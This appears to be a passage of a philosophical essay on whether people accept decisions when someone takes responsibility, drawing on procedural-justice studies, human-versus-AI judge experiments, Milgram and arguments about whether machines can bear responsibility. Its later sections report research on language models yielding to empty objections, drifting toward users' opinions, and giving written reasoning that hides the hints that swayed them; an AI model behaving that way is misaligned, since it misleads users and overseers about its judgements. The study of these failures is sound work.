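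Even a fair lottery needs someone to run it properly. In 1969, American officials drew birth dates to decide the order in which young men would be drafted for the Vietnam War. They hadn't mixed the capsules containing the dates well, so men born late in the year were more likely to be called early. People blamed the officials, who changed the method for the next draw. The officials had to answer for whether every date had the same chance, though not for which dates came up.

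### Electronic line calling

Having someone answer for a decision may have another drawback, because it gives the loser someone to argue with. Tennis players used to argue with line judges. In 2025, Wimbledon replaced all of its line judges with cameras that track the ball and a recorded voice that announces when it is out. The players couldn't argue with the voice, and mostly played on.

Players can play on without accepting a call, however. The British players Emma Raducanu and Jack Draper both said after losing matches that year that they doubted some of the calls. They had complied without treating the matter as settled. They questioned the system's accuracy, which fits Raz's account better than the argument about responsibility.

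During a fourth-round match between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova and Sonay Kartal, the voice was silent when one of Kartal's shots landed clearly out. The umpire stopped play and had the point replayed. Pavlyuchenkova, who would otherwise have won the game, lost it and complained that it had been stolen from her, but she won the match. The All England Club, which runs the tournament, found that an operator had switched off part of the system by mistake. The system had missed three calls, two of which the umpire had made himself, unaware that it was off. The club apologised to both players and removed the operators' ability to switch off the tracking by hand.

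Whether a ball touched a line is a matter of measurement, even when people measure it by eye, so the camera system is a poor counterexample to an argument about judgements. Ebrahimi Afrouzi makes a related point about traffic lights and breathalysers, which he says make no legal demands of their own. The law requires drivers to stop when the light is red. Similarly, the rules of tennis determine who wins the point, and the cameras supply a fact needed to apply them. The umpire's decision to replay the point left more room for judgement, and that was the decision Pavlyuchenkova disputed at the time.

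The club's apology shows that people were responsible all along, and that players turned to them once the system failed. But the club took responsibility for keeping the system running, and didn't offer to defend each call. A benefits agency could do the same by testing its system, apologising for breakdowns and compensating the people affected, and still have nobody who would take responsibility for the decision to refuse the claimant.

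## What experiments show about the judgements people accept

We can't tell whether people accept a decision just by watching what they do, because tennis players who doubt the line-calling cameras still play on. To test whether people more readily accept a judgement when someone takes responsibility for it, a researcher would have to vary who takes responsibility, keep everything else the same, and find out whether the people affected treat the matter as settled. Most researchers have instead measured something close to acceptance, such as whether people think a procedure is fair or whether they would let a machine decide.

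### Fair treatment

The psychologist Tom Tyler has long studied why people accept decisions that go against them. *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) draws on his telephone interviews with 1,575 people in Chicago, 804 of whom gave a second interview about a year later. They said how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding and littering, and how the police and courts had treated them. People who reported fair treatment were more likely to see the authorities as legitimate, and those who saw them as legitimate reported breaking the law less.

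Tyler later came closer to measuring acceptance. In *Trust in the Law* (2002), he and Yuen Huo asked more than 1,600 residents of Los Angeles and Oakland about a recent encounter with the police or a court, including whether they had willingly accepted the decision. Fair treatment and trust in the official's motives predicted willing acceptance better than a favourable outcome did.

Tyler usually lists four things that make a procedure seem fair: people can have their say, the official is neutral, she treats them with respect, and she seems to mean well. Taking responsibility for the result isn't on the list, and an official could meet all four conditions and still refuse to do it. A defender of the second premise might say that people judge an official's motives partly by whether she is willing to explain herself, but Tyler's surveys don't isolate this.

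The surveys also can't establish cause and effect, as Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep pointed out in a 2017 review. A claimant who accepted a refusal for reasons unrelated to how the tribunal treated her may remember it as kinder than it was.

Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley ran an experiment that avoids this problem. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), they let some students give their opinion before an experimenter set them a work target. Other students could speak only after he had announced the target, and a third group couldn't speak at all. The students who spoke too late to change anything still thought the procedure was fairer than those who never spoke. People may value a hearing for its own sake, or they may just be easily satisfied. The second possibility would be worrying, because officials could make a procedure seem fairer by holding hearings that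 can't affect the decision.

### Human and machine judges

Researchers have since used similar measures to compare human judges with artificial ones. Three groups did so before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when most participants would have imagined something more like a calculator than a chatbot. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, asked people in the United States and Canada whether a person or a machine should be allowed to make certain life-changing decisions. Yalcin and colleagues, in *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms*, measured trust in human and algorithmic judges. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, asked Americans how fair a legal procedure was. The participants in the experiments below each read about either a human or a machine, and rated the human higher on average:

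| Experiment | Participants | What they rated | Human's lead | Lead in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigman and Gray, driving | 242 | Permissibility, 1 to 5 | 1.53 | 1.60 |
| Bigman and Gray, parole | 241 | Permissibility, 1 to 5 | 1.62 | 1.61 |
| Bigman and Gray, failed surgery | 240 | Permissibility, 1 to 5 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Bigman and Gray, failed drone strike | 242 | Permissibility, 1 to 5 | 1.28 | 1.26 |
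| Yalcin and colleagues | About 600 | Trust | 0.93 | About 0.5 |
| Chen and colleagues, three kinds of case | 1,710 | Fairness, 1 to 7 | 0.47 | About 0.2 |
| Chen and colleagues, bail only | 5,086 | Fairness, 1 to 7 | 0.58 | About 0.3 |

(A standard deviation measures how widely the ratings vary. The last three figures in that column are estimates from the statistics that the researchers published.)

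None of these ratings measures acceptance. Someone can think that a machine should never have been given the job and still accept its decision, or think that a procedure was fair and still contest the result. The participants also read about other people's cases and had no stake in the outcome.

It is also unclear what participants liked about the human judges. Bigman and Gray's parole study compared a supercomputer called CompNet with a committee of legal experts, mental health experts and members of the community. Participants rated each from 1 to 5 on how well it could think and plan, and on how much it could feel. CompNet scored 2.73 for thinking and 1.20 for feeling, while the committee scored 3.88 and 3.70. These differences statistically accounted for about 60% of the aversion to CompNet. In the surgery and drone studies, the aversion that remained after accounting for such differences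 was not statistically significant.

This suggests that people object to machines because machines seem to lack minds, but people who already dislike the idea of machines deciding parole may also rate them poorly on everything else. Bigman and Gray tested the explanation more directly by making a machine seem more capable of feeling, and this didn't reduce the aversion. The aversion did shrink when they made the machine's greater expertise especially obvious, or when the machine only advised a human who made the decision.

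The committee also differs from CompNet in that its members could explain a parole decision and be blamed for it. We would therefore expect Bigman and Gray's results if people cared about responsibility, but also if they cared only about minds or expertise.

Chen and colleagues tried harder to make their judges comparable. Everyone read about a man called John Smith, who lost his case. He failed to get a refund for a camera with a smudged lens, or a court denied him bail, or he received the maximum sentence for manslaughter. Some participants read that a human decided the case and others that an algorithm did, but the researchers described both as highly competent. They also varied whether John had a hearing and whether anyone could follow how the judge had reached the decision. (At a hearing before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words and assessed his credibility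 and emotions.)

In the larger experiment, a hearing raised the fairness rating by 0.29 points and an understandable decision raised it by 0.30. Each raised the algorithm's rating about as much as the human judge's. An algorithm with both scored about as well as a human judge with neither.

The human's lead was 0.56 points for sentencing and 0.35 for the smudged lens. A larger lead for sentencing is what we would expect if people wanted a responsible judge mainly for questions that take judgement, but a difference that size could easily be due to chance. In a clearer result, Yalcin and colleagues found that people trusted the algorithm even less when a case was emotionally complicated, but not when it was technically complicated. *Algorithms in the court* describes earlier findings on fairness as mixed, with some researchers concluding that people's views depend on the task.

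Chen and colleagues also estimated what explains the gap, though they caution that this analysis relies on strong assumptions. They attributed 29% of it to beliefs about accuracy, 27% to beliefs about thoroughness, 12% to whether the judge understood John's perspective and only 2% to whether he felt he could voice his arguments. If these shares can be added, nearly 30% of the gap remains unexplained. Some of that could be because people want someone to answer for the decision, but the researchers didn't ask about this.

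The accuracy figure makes it hard to rule out competence as an explanation. The researchers told participants in both versions that the judge could assess the case very accurately, but many evidently didn't believe this of the algorithm. Telling people that a tribunal and a system are equally reliable, as in the benefit case, doesn't mean they will believe it.

### A human with the final say

Four years later, some of the same researchers ran two experiments with 7,651 people, adding a third kind of judge, a human who sees an algorithm's recommendation but makes the final decision (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*). Participants again considered the algorithm on its own less fair than the human judge, but they considered the human with the algorithm as fair as the human alone. According to NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness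 Gap*, a seminar announcement, the researchers also varied whether the human judge reviewed the case thoroughly or only briefly, and even a brief review was enough to close the fairness gap.

This experiment comes closest to testing whether responsibility matters. A reviewer who spends little time on a case adds little thoroughness and can hardly have got to know the defendant, but she has the final say and can be held responsible for the decision. If participants wanted only someone to hold responsible, we would expect a brief review to satisfy them.

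However, adding a human changes several things at once. Participants may have thought that even a quick look would catch absurd mistakes, or they may have found it normal for a person to judge. The researchers didn't include a human who reviewed the decision but refused to take responsibility for it, so we can't tell whether the human's responsibility mattered. They also measured perceived fairness rather than acceptance.

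Chen and colleagues worry about "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a bad algorithm look respectable. The reviewer who glances at the recommendation resembles the cold judge, and participants seem to have been satisfied with that reviewer. Their satisfaction does not support the normative reading of the premise.

A human reviewer doesn't reassure everyone equally. In the published experiments, the reviewer closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a survey of research on public attitudes, reports a similar division in a 2024 American study by Kim and Peng. People generally preferred human judges, but members of racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did. This fits Susienka's suggestion that people who have suffered from biased courts might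 prefer a machine. Someone who expects a judge to be prejudiced may care little about her willingness to take responsibility for a decision.

People are less hostile to milder uses of AI. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) reports that people leaned slightly towards thinking the benefits of AI in legal mediation outweigh its risks, with an average of 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated the fairness of AI recommendations in general at 2.92. But a mediator normally can't impose a result, so people could be happy to use an AI mediator and still be unwilling to accept an AI's verdict.

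### Whom people expect to explain

People might prefer human judges because they think only humans can be responsible. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) tested part of this idea in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* by asking people about responsibility. About 400 Americans took part in two experiments based on real defendants in Florida. Each participant read eight cases, half involving a human and half an AI program. The human or program advised a judge on bail in the first experiment and made the bail decision in the second. Participants rated their agreement with statements about eight kinds of responsibility, for example that the program should justify its decision, take the blame for it or compensate people harmed by it.

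Participants agreed most strongly that the adviser or decision-maker should give a justification. They expected this as much from a program that decided on bail as from a human judge, and only slightly less from a program that gave advice. They also assigned similar amounts of blame to humans and programs. Some people even want to punish machines. But participants gave humans more responsibility for the task itself, including the authority to do it and a duty to make sure somebody protects the defendant's rights.

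This complicates the descriptive premise, because if people already expect machines to answer for decisions as humans do, the wish for an answerable judge can't easily explain why they prefer human judges. But "the program should justify its decision" is ambiguous. A participant might agree with it because she wants a printout of the reasons, while knowing that the program can't defend them at a hearing or be embarrassed if they turn out to be wrong. She might also mean that a judge ought to justify its decisions, and think that the program fails to do so.

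Of the eight kinds of responsibility, participants assigned blame and compensation the least, to humans as well as programs. Lima and colleagues suggest that participants may not have thought compensation appropriate in bail cases, or may have expected the court or government to pay it. Either way, people don't seem to expect judges to pay for their mistakes themselves, so judges' immunity from lawsuits may do little to make people less willing to accept their judgements.

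None of the questions was about acceptance. Lima and colleagues could have asked each participant whether the defendant should let the decision stand, then checked whether the answers correlated with any of the eight kinds of responsibility.

### Advice from chatbots

Outside the courtroom, people often rate machine judgements highly. In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise*, Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) showed Americans moral advice from GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, and from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. Appiah puts his name to his advice and answers to his readers, but participants were rating the text of the advice. Volokh would say that we should evaluate judges in the same way, by what they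 write.

People become warier when they know they are dealing with a machine. Simon Myers and Jim Everett ran four studies with 2,604 participants for *People Expect Artificial Moral Advisors to Be More Utilitarian and Distrust Utilitarian Moral Advisors* (2025). Participants trusted AI advisers less than human ones. They particularly distrusted advisers, human or AI, who gave utilitarian advice, which recommends whatever produces the best overall result, even if it harms someone. Even when participants agreed with an AI adviser's decision, they expected to disagree with that adviser more in future than they would with a human.

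That last finding resembles the case of the claimant who believes the unsigned letter without accepting it. She hasn't given the system's next verdict any standing, and may not have given this one much. Myers and Everett's participants may have had responsibility in mind, but they may also have thought an AI adviser has worse values.

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in a preprint called *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, found that AI systems persuaded people better than debate champions did. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money, so their effect went beyond polite praise for a machine's writing.

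But someone who has changed her mind no longer needs a reason to submit, because she now agrees. Suppose a chatbot convinces the claimant that she doesn't qualify. If her sister then finds a flaw in the chatbot's argument, the claimant will go back to thinking she qualifies and will probably reopen the dispute. If she had instead accepted the tribunal's refusal without agreeing with it, she would have learned nothing new from her sister's argument, because she already thought the refusal was wrong.

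Persuasion reduces the number of cases in which we need acceptance. An agency with a very persuasive system might face fewer appeals than one with honest officials who explain themselves badly. Anyone who counted appeals would then conclude that claimants accepted the system's decisions, when they had actually been persuaded that the decisions were right. We can distinguish acceptance from persuasion only among people who still think the verdict is wrong.

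### Milgram's experimenter

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments are the most famous case in which someone took responsibility and others stopped resisting. At Yale in the early 1960s, he recruited volunteers for what he said was a study of memory. An experimenter in a lab coat told each volunteer to shock another man for every wrong answer, raising the voltage each time. The other man was Milgram's accomplice and received no shocks, but in most versions the volunteer could hear him cry out and demand to leave. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 men continued to the last switch, marked 450 volts.

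Deciding whether to continue took judgement, and the experimenter always judged that participants should. He answered objections from a script that ran from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice". He could also say that he was responsible. In *Obedience to Authority* (1974), Milgram describes how a man he calls Fred Prozi asked who would take responsibility if something happened to the other man. The experimenter said that he would and told Prozi to go on, and Prozi did.

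Milgram thought that people who follow orders come to see themselves as instruments of somebody else's wishes. In his view, they feel responsible to the person giving the orders, but not for what they do when following them. If he was right, an offer to take responsibility can be enough to make people act against their conscience.

But Milgram didn't test the effect of the offer. The experimenter made it to people who asked, presumably the more worried ones, and no comparison group was told that nobody was responsible. In another variation, the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, and only 9 of 40 men continued to the end. He was just as responsible on the telephone, which suggests that his presence mattered more than his responsibility.

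Milgram also asked 118 participants afterwards to divide the responsibility between themselves, the experimenter and the man receiving the shocks:

| | Participants who obeyed | Participants who refused |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves | 36% | 48% |
| The experimenter | 38% | 39% |
| The man receiving the shocks | 25% | 13% |

(The first column doesn't add up to 100% because of rounding.)

People who obeyed the experimenter and people who refused assigned him almost exactly the same share of the responsibility. If people obeyed because they had passed their responsibility to him, those who obeyed should have assigned him much more. They did take less responsibility themselves, but they assigned the difference to their victim. They also answered after they knew what they had done, so they may have been making excuses.

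Later researchers reached different conclusions about what participants said. David Mantell and Robert Panzarella (1976) repeated the experiment in Germany and found that many obedient participants still held themselves responsible. They rejected the idea that obedient people always give up their responsibility. Jerry Burger, Zackary Girgis and Caroline Manning (2011), in *In Their Own Words*, studied comments from a milder American version that stopped at 150 volts. People who refused to go on were much more likely to have said that they felt responsible. This fits Milgram's theory better, though deciding to stop may have made them feel responsible.

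Alexander Haslam, Stephen Reicher and colleagues (2015) read the questionnaires Milgram's participants had returned and found that many were pleased to have contributed to science. They argue that people continued because they identified with the experimenter's goals. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz (2017) listened to recordings of interviews held just after the sessions, in which many of the obedient participants explained that they hadn't thought the man was really in danger. On either account, participants continued because of what they believed about the experiment, and the experimenter's responsibility was at most part of the reason they believed it.

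It is also unclear whether they accepted the experimenter's judgement. Many argued, sweated and pleaded with him while they pressed the switches. Like the tennis players, they complied without accepting the judgement, although some may have stopped arguing once they had his assurance.

Even if Prozi accepted the judgement because the experimenter took responsibility for it, the experimenter had done little to earn that acceptance. He offered to take the blame, but when participants pressed him for reasons, he returned to the script instead of defending his decision. He gave no sign that he might withdraw the order, whatever they told him about the screams. Of the four abilities to look for in a judge, he claimed only the ability to bear the consequences, and Prozi couldn't know whether he would bear them.

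Even a sincere offer couldn't have relieved Prozi of responsibility for his own actions, just as the tribunal's finding didn't relieve the council official who stopped the meal deliveries. A claimant who accepts a refusal gives up only something of her own, but Prozi was giving up somebody else's safety. His trust was misplaced, and the offer gave him no reason to continue, although the same words might give a claimant a reason to stop arguing.

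### The missing experiment

None of these studies varied only whether someone took responsibility for a judgement. Replacing a human judge with a machine changes at least four things that might matter to people. Unlike the machine, a human judge can take responsibility, has a mind and can listen, and people tend to think she is better at the job.

To separate them, the participants would need something to lose. Locci and Massoni (2025), in *Judged by Robots*, studied human and automated punishers in a public good game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. For a question that takes judgement, researchers could instead ask people to spend an hour on a difficult task and then apply for a £20 bonus, which goes to anyone who made a "reasonable effort". The experiment could run like this:

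1. **Competence.** Participants practise predicting how often a human assessor and a computer system make mistakes, and see the results, until they expect the same error rate from both. The researchers choose an assessor and a system that really do have the same record.
2. **Voice.** Everyone records the same kind of statement. Either the assessor or the system considers it and produces a decision with reasons.
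3. **Belief.** People whose applications fail read the reasons and say how likely they think it is that the refusal is correct. They don't yet know whether anyone will answer for it.
4. **Responsibility.** A coin toss then determines whether a named person adopts the decision. If she does, she promises to defend or withdraw it, and loses part of her own pay if an independent panel finds it unreasonable. Otherwise, participants can put the same questions to a help desk, which gives equally informative answers but won't defend the decision as its own.
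5. **Acceptance.** Participants can pay £1 to have the independent panel look at the case. They get the same chance a week later.

The coin toss comes after the decision so that the prospect of losing money can't have made the assessor more careful, which rules out the incentive account. The researchers also ask about belief before the toss. If they asked only afterwards, the signature might already have persuaded some people, and those who still disagreed with a signed refusal would be a more stubborn group than those who disagreed with an unsigned one.

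Perceived mind would differ between the assessor and the system, but not between an assessor who answers for her decision and one who doesn't. Among people who still think the refusal is wrong, the competing explanations therefore predict different results:

| What earns acceptance | Assessor, someone answers | Assessor, nobody answers | System, someone answers | System, nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
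| Taking responsibility | Fewer disputes | More disputes | Fewer disputes | More disputes |
| A human mind | Fewer disputes | Fewer disputes | More disputes | More disputes |
| Competence and voice only | No difference | No difference | No difference | No difference |

When the system decides, the person who answers for the decision is adopting one she didn't make, and it is debatable whether she can take responsibility for it. If her promise reduced disputes about the assessor's decisions but not the system's, participants would seem to doubt that she can.

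A named person gives people someone to argue with, which weakens the measure of acceptance. More of them might pay the £1 at first simply because a dispute looks worthwhile. The researchers should therefore also count how many people stop after receiving an answer, and ask them whether they consider the matter closed or have just had enough.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose that, among people who think the refusal is wrong, 60% dispute it when nobody answers for it and 50% dispute it when somebody does. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 385 such people in each of the four groups, or 1,540 in all. That is about a fifth as many as Chen and colleagues recruited for their 2026 experiments, but each would first have to lose a claim of their own and still believe they deserved to win.

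## Whether an artifact can take responsibility

In the proposed experiment, a person promises to answer for some of the system's decisions. Having the system print "I take full responsibility for this decision" at the bottom of each letter would be easier, but few claimants would take that seriously. According to the third premise, they would be right not to, because an artifact cannot take responsibility.

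We can test the premise by checking whether an artifact has the four abilities that let a judge take responsibility for a decision: to be its author, to defend or withdraw it, to repair the harm it causes, and to suffer a consequence that matters to the judge. Requiring all four would set the standard too high, because jurors can't defend a verdict or repair the harm it does, and most people still think of the verdict as theirs.

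Most of the recent evidence concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots. They produce text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, and they could easily write the claimant's letter.

### Whose assessment it is

The gauge measured the claimant's grip but did not assess whether she could cook. A language model that reads her file does something more like judging, since its verdict would probably change if her scan or her account of the pain did. But if the assessment is the model's own, it shouldn't depend much on who is asking.

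*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) tested this with seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models judged people's conduct and opinions, first in an independent evaluation and then in a reply to the user. In the replies, models that had partly disagreed often agreed fully or took no side. Models that had disagreed outright often moved to partial disagreement, but rarely or never to agreement. A tactful doctor behaves in much the same way, so this is some evidence that a model's assessment stays stable even when its reply is softer.

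*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) examined 300 conversations between 13 models and users who agreed with a claim, disagreed with it or were neutral. Under direct questioning, the share of verdicts that matched the user's opinion rose from 22% to 71% as the conversations went on. This is weaker evidence of the user's influence than it looks, because a model that always took the same side would match half of the users if the two opinions were equally common, and the low starting figure may partly reflect models declining to take sides. When the user was neutral, the models took a side in 96% of the direct conversations by the fourth turn. So they can reach a verdict, but the user's opinion seems to influence which one.

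It matters less that a company gave the model its values, because Watson would attribute a tribunal member's refusal to her even if she had learned her values from her family.

### Which thing would own the decision

Even if the letter expresses an assessment, we need to know which entity holds that assessment. In *Till I can get my satisfaction*, a review of research on punishing AI, Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) ask what would count as "the accused" when a system is distributed or exists in different versions. The same problem arises if the system refuses the claim in March, the supplier updates the system in June, and the claimant wants to question it in September.

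The trained model is one candidate for taking responsibility. It is a very large set of numbers, which other customers may also be using to write recipes and computer code. But the model only had a tendency to refuse people like the claimant. A running copy of it read her file and stopped when it had finished the letter. Another copy might have decided differently, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If seven out of ten copies refuse her claim, it isn't obvious whether the model's view is that she can cook or that she probably can, or whether it has a view at all.

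Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds described a similar problem in "Role Play with Large Language Models" (2023), using the game of twenty questions. A person who plays it thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot can answer every question consistently, but if the player goes back and asks it to reveal the object a second time, it may name a different one that fits the same answers. It need not have settled on anything. (A system that keeps private notes could write the object down first.)

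The product is a better candidate. It includes the model, the agency's instructions and the case records, so it still exists in September and can retrieve what it decided in March. Taking responsibility involves commitments about the future. If the running copy promises to reconsider when a new scan arrives, the promise is worthless unless the product stores it and a later copy acts on it. Courts have a similar arrangement, since a new judge may enforce an order that a retired colleague made. But this arrangement makes the product more like a small institution than a person, and some of its assessment would come from instructions that the agency wrote.

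### Yielding to any objection

A judge who takes responsibility for a verdict will keep it when an objection is bad and give it up when an objection is good. Researchers have mostly tested how language models respond to empty objections. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) recounts that Philippe Laban and colleagues found that models reversed their answers about 46% of the time when asked "Are you sure?", and that accuracy fell by an average of 17%. These figures are averages across ten models and seven tasks, according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), which warns that such results depend on how researchers frame the challenge. The figures also date from 2024, so they may not describe current models.

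These reversals can make a model less accurate. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that pressure made small versions of Qwen and Llama abandon 41.8% and 43.1% of their right answers for wrong ones, but correct only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong answers. At those rates, a system that started with 90 right answers out of 100 would have about 53 after being challenged once on each.

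*Not One Belief* (2026) also found that empty challenges make models abandon correct answers without fixing wrong ones. But *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that even a bare challenge can lead a model to correct itself if it has room to reason before answering. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) ran about 760,000 controlled replays of short exchanges with eleven frontier models and found that one model reworked problems and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. Pressure had several times more effect when a model was nearly undecided, as it could easily be about the claimant's case.

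If she writes back "Are you sure?", the system may award her the benefit, but she may lose it again if an accountant at the agency then asks the same question. Neither verdict gives anyone much to accept, because each lasts only until the next person complains. She also couldn't treat the reversal of the refusal as an admission that it was wrong, since the system would probably have reversed a correct refusal too. The council official who referred his neighbour to the tribunal would be no better off. If he passed on the challenge, the system would drop the finding instead of defending it.

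Stubbornness isn't the remedy. *Room to Reconsider* cites an analysis of the internal pattern associated with telling users what they want to hear, which found that the pattern also affects whether a model agrees with users who are correct. Engineers who simply made a system harder to move might therefore make it deaf to the claimant who points out that it never received her latest scan. A fairer measure of whether a system stands behind its verdicts would be:

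chance of withdrawing after a good objection − chance of withdrawing after an empty one

A system scores zero if it always gives in or never does. Most of the experiments above measure only the second probability, so they can show that a system gives in too easily, but not that a firmer system changes its judgement when given a good reason.

People also give in to pressure that comes without reasons. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants comparing the lengths of lines agreed with a unanimous, plainly mistaken group about a third of the time. We would conclude that some people often fail to stand behind a judgement, not that people are unable to. The same reasoning applies to language models, some of which already do better than others.

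### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A system could stick to its verdict and still give the claimant the wrong reasons for it. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, gave models multiple-choice questions with hints, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, the models usually argued for the answer as though the hint had played no part.

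Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found something similar in people in a study published in 1977. Shoppers asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings strongly favoured the pair on the right, but they attributed their choice to quality and never to position. Judge Mann, who flipped a coin and wrote an opinion based on settled law, knew that his stated reasons had not produced his decision. If judges can take responsibility for a decision only when their stated reasons produced it, many human judges can take responsibility for fewer decisions than they think.

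A judge can also adopt reasons after the verdict. The cold judge could read the file for the first time at the hearing and come to stand by the refusal for the reasons his clerk had given. The claimant needs the verdict to depend on those reasons from then on. If the letter says that she can cook because she can rest between steps, and she proves that she can't stand up again after resting, he should reverse the refusal. If the refusal really depended on her postcode, she could disprove the stated reason and still be refused.

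Engineers can test which facts affected a system's judgement by changing one fact in the file at a time and running the system again, which nobody can do with a tribunal member. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka have proposed an "ethical black box", a recorder like an aircraft's that would log a robot's internal states so that investigators could reconstruct what happened. In this respect, a machine might eventually be easier to hold to its reasons than a person.

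### Repairing a wrong refusal

If the system wrongly refused the claimant because it misread a common type of scan, it could search every other file for the same mistake in an afternoon, which no tribunal member could do. But someone would have to discover the mistake and start the search, unless the agency had built the system to look for its own errors and reopen decisions. The trained model usually doesn't learn from her case, because its parameters stay fixed until the supplier changes them. Any information about the mistake would have to be kept in the product's records.

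The system also has no money to compensate her with. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misled about discounted fares. The airline's defence seemed to imply that the chatbot, which could not have refunded the fare, was responsible for its own actions. Ungless and colleagues cite the case as an attempt at "agency laundering", in which a company distances itself from outcomes it is responsible for.

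A legislature could make an artifact legally liable for harm. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the European Commission consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for compensating for any damage they cause. A system with its own fund and the authority to spend it could pay the claimant what she was owed, but an insurer can also do that without taking responsibility for the decision. The fund would let the system repair some of the harm, but it would not give the system a reason to regret the decision.

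### What a machine could lose

The fourth ability is the hardest for a machine to have. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asked whether we could hold the machine responsible. We could dock its wages if it earned any, lock it up, give electric shocks to its damage sensors, or destroy it. Sparrow argues that none of this would be punishment unless the machine suffered in a way we find morally compelling. A grieving relative who asked whether the machine had suffered enough would not be comforted to hear that its maintenance had been neglected.

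Sparrow adds a further test, which is that if we punished the machine and then discovered that another aircraft had dropped the bomb, we should feel that we had seriously wronged it and owed it compensation. A machine that passed this test would be a full moral person, and he points out that there would then be little reason to send it to war in place of a soldier. He believes that machines will never pass, but says that he doesn't try to settle the matter.

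Sparrow's argument is about punishment, which judges rarely face for their mistakes, but it also applies to the milder consequences they do face. A tribunal member may lie awake after a reversal, even if nobody penalises her. Engineers can lower a system's score whenever a higher body reverses it, and it will then produce fewer decisions of the kind that get reversed. This changes its behaviour as a threat might change hers, though as far as anyone knows the system doesn't dread the lower score. Sparrow's requirement that punishment must hurt is therefore consistent with a machine improving under correction without minding that it was wrong.

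In passages that Florio translates in the Comparative Law Review, Greco says that holding a machine responsible relies on "a diluted and blunt understanding of responsibility". He thinks this would be true even if research made it seem that machines could think, because anything that can be backed up has no reason to fear for its own unique existence. He also sees the idea of a guilty machine as a claim about people, one that makes sense only if we already think of ourselves as little more than information.

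The point about backups doesn't seem right. If doctors could copy a judge's brain every night and restore her after a fatal accident, she would have less reason to fear death, but she could still be ashamed of sending an innocent man to prison, and he could still demand an explanation from her. And building a system that nobody could copy wouldn't make it any more responsible. Greco could rely instead on the claim that machines don't feel anything. But he assumes that claim when he says that future research might give only the impression of thought, and a reader who doubts it will want an argument.

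Many people seem willing to punish machines. In experiments described by Ungless and colleagues, Gabriel Lima and colleagues found that participants wanted to punish AI systems for causing harm, but were mostly unwilling to give them the assets or independence that the researchers considered necessary for punishment. Participants also doubted that punishment would work as retribution or as a deterrent. In another experiment, by Richard Ferdig and Punya Mishra, people gave up some of their own reward to reduce the reward of a computer that had cheated them, although they later acknowledged that money meant nothing to it.

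These findings are about the people who were harmed and don't show that a machine can bear responsibility. Medieval courts tried pigs and other animals, but the verdicts didn't make the animals responsible for what they had done. The wish to punish a machine may still matter in practice, because people who feel wronged by it may not be satisfied when somebody else is punished. Ungless and colleagues call this possibility a "satisfaction gap". On Sparrow's account, however, nobody can fulfil a claimant's wish to see the system suffer.

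### Companies have no feelings either

The best objection to the third premise is the example of companies. They are artifacts and have no feelings, but we blame them, demand explanations from them and expect them to apologise. If companies can take responsibility, feelings can't be necessary for it.

The philosopher Philip Pettit has defended the first part of this argument, partly with the case of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*. The ferry sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but no individual bore as much legal responsibility as the disaster seemed to call for. Pettit thinks we should have been able to hold the company itself responsible.

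List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, extends this to machines. He doesn't argue that a system must be responsible because otherwise nobody would be, since a hurricane doesn't become responsible when there is nobody else to blame. Instead, he sets three conditions:

1. The entity can make judgements about what is right and wrong, and respond to them.
2. It has the information it needs to make them, or reasonable access to it.
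3. It has enough control to choose between its options.

A well-run company can meet these conditions through its procedures, for example by having an ethics committee whose decisions it follows. Pettit calls such a company "conversable", meaning that we can challenge its conduct by giving it reasons. List accepts that existing AI systems fall far short of this standard, but sees no reason in principle why electronic hardware should prevent a system from meeting it. He regards companies as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of chips.

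He proposes that regulators let autonomous systems make high-stakes decisions only if the systems, or at least their legal representatives, are fit to be held responsible. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, replies that requiring moral AI would be too demanding, given the technical difficulties and the other ways to check a system's quality. This objection to the regulation leaves open whether a system could ever be fit to be held responsible.

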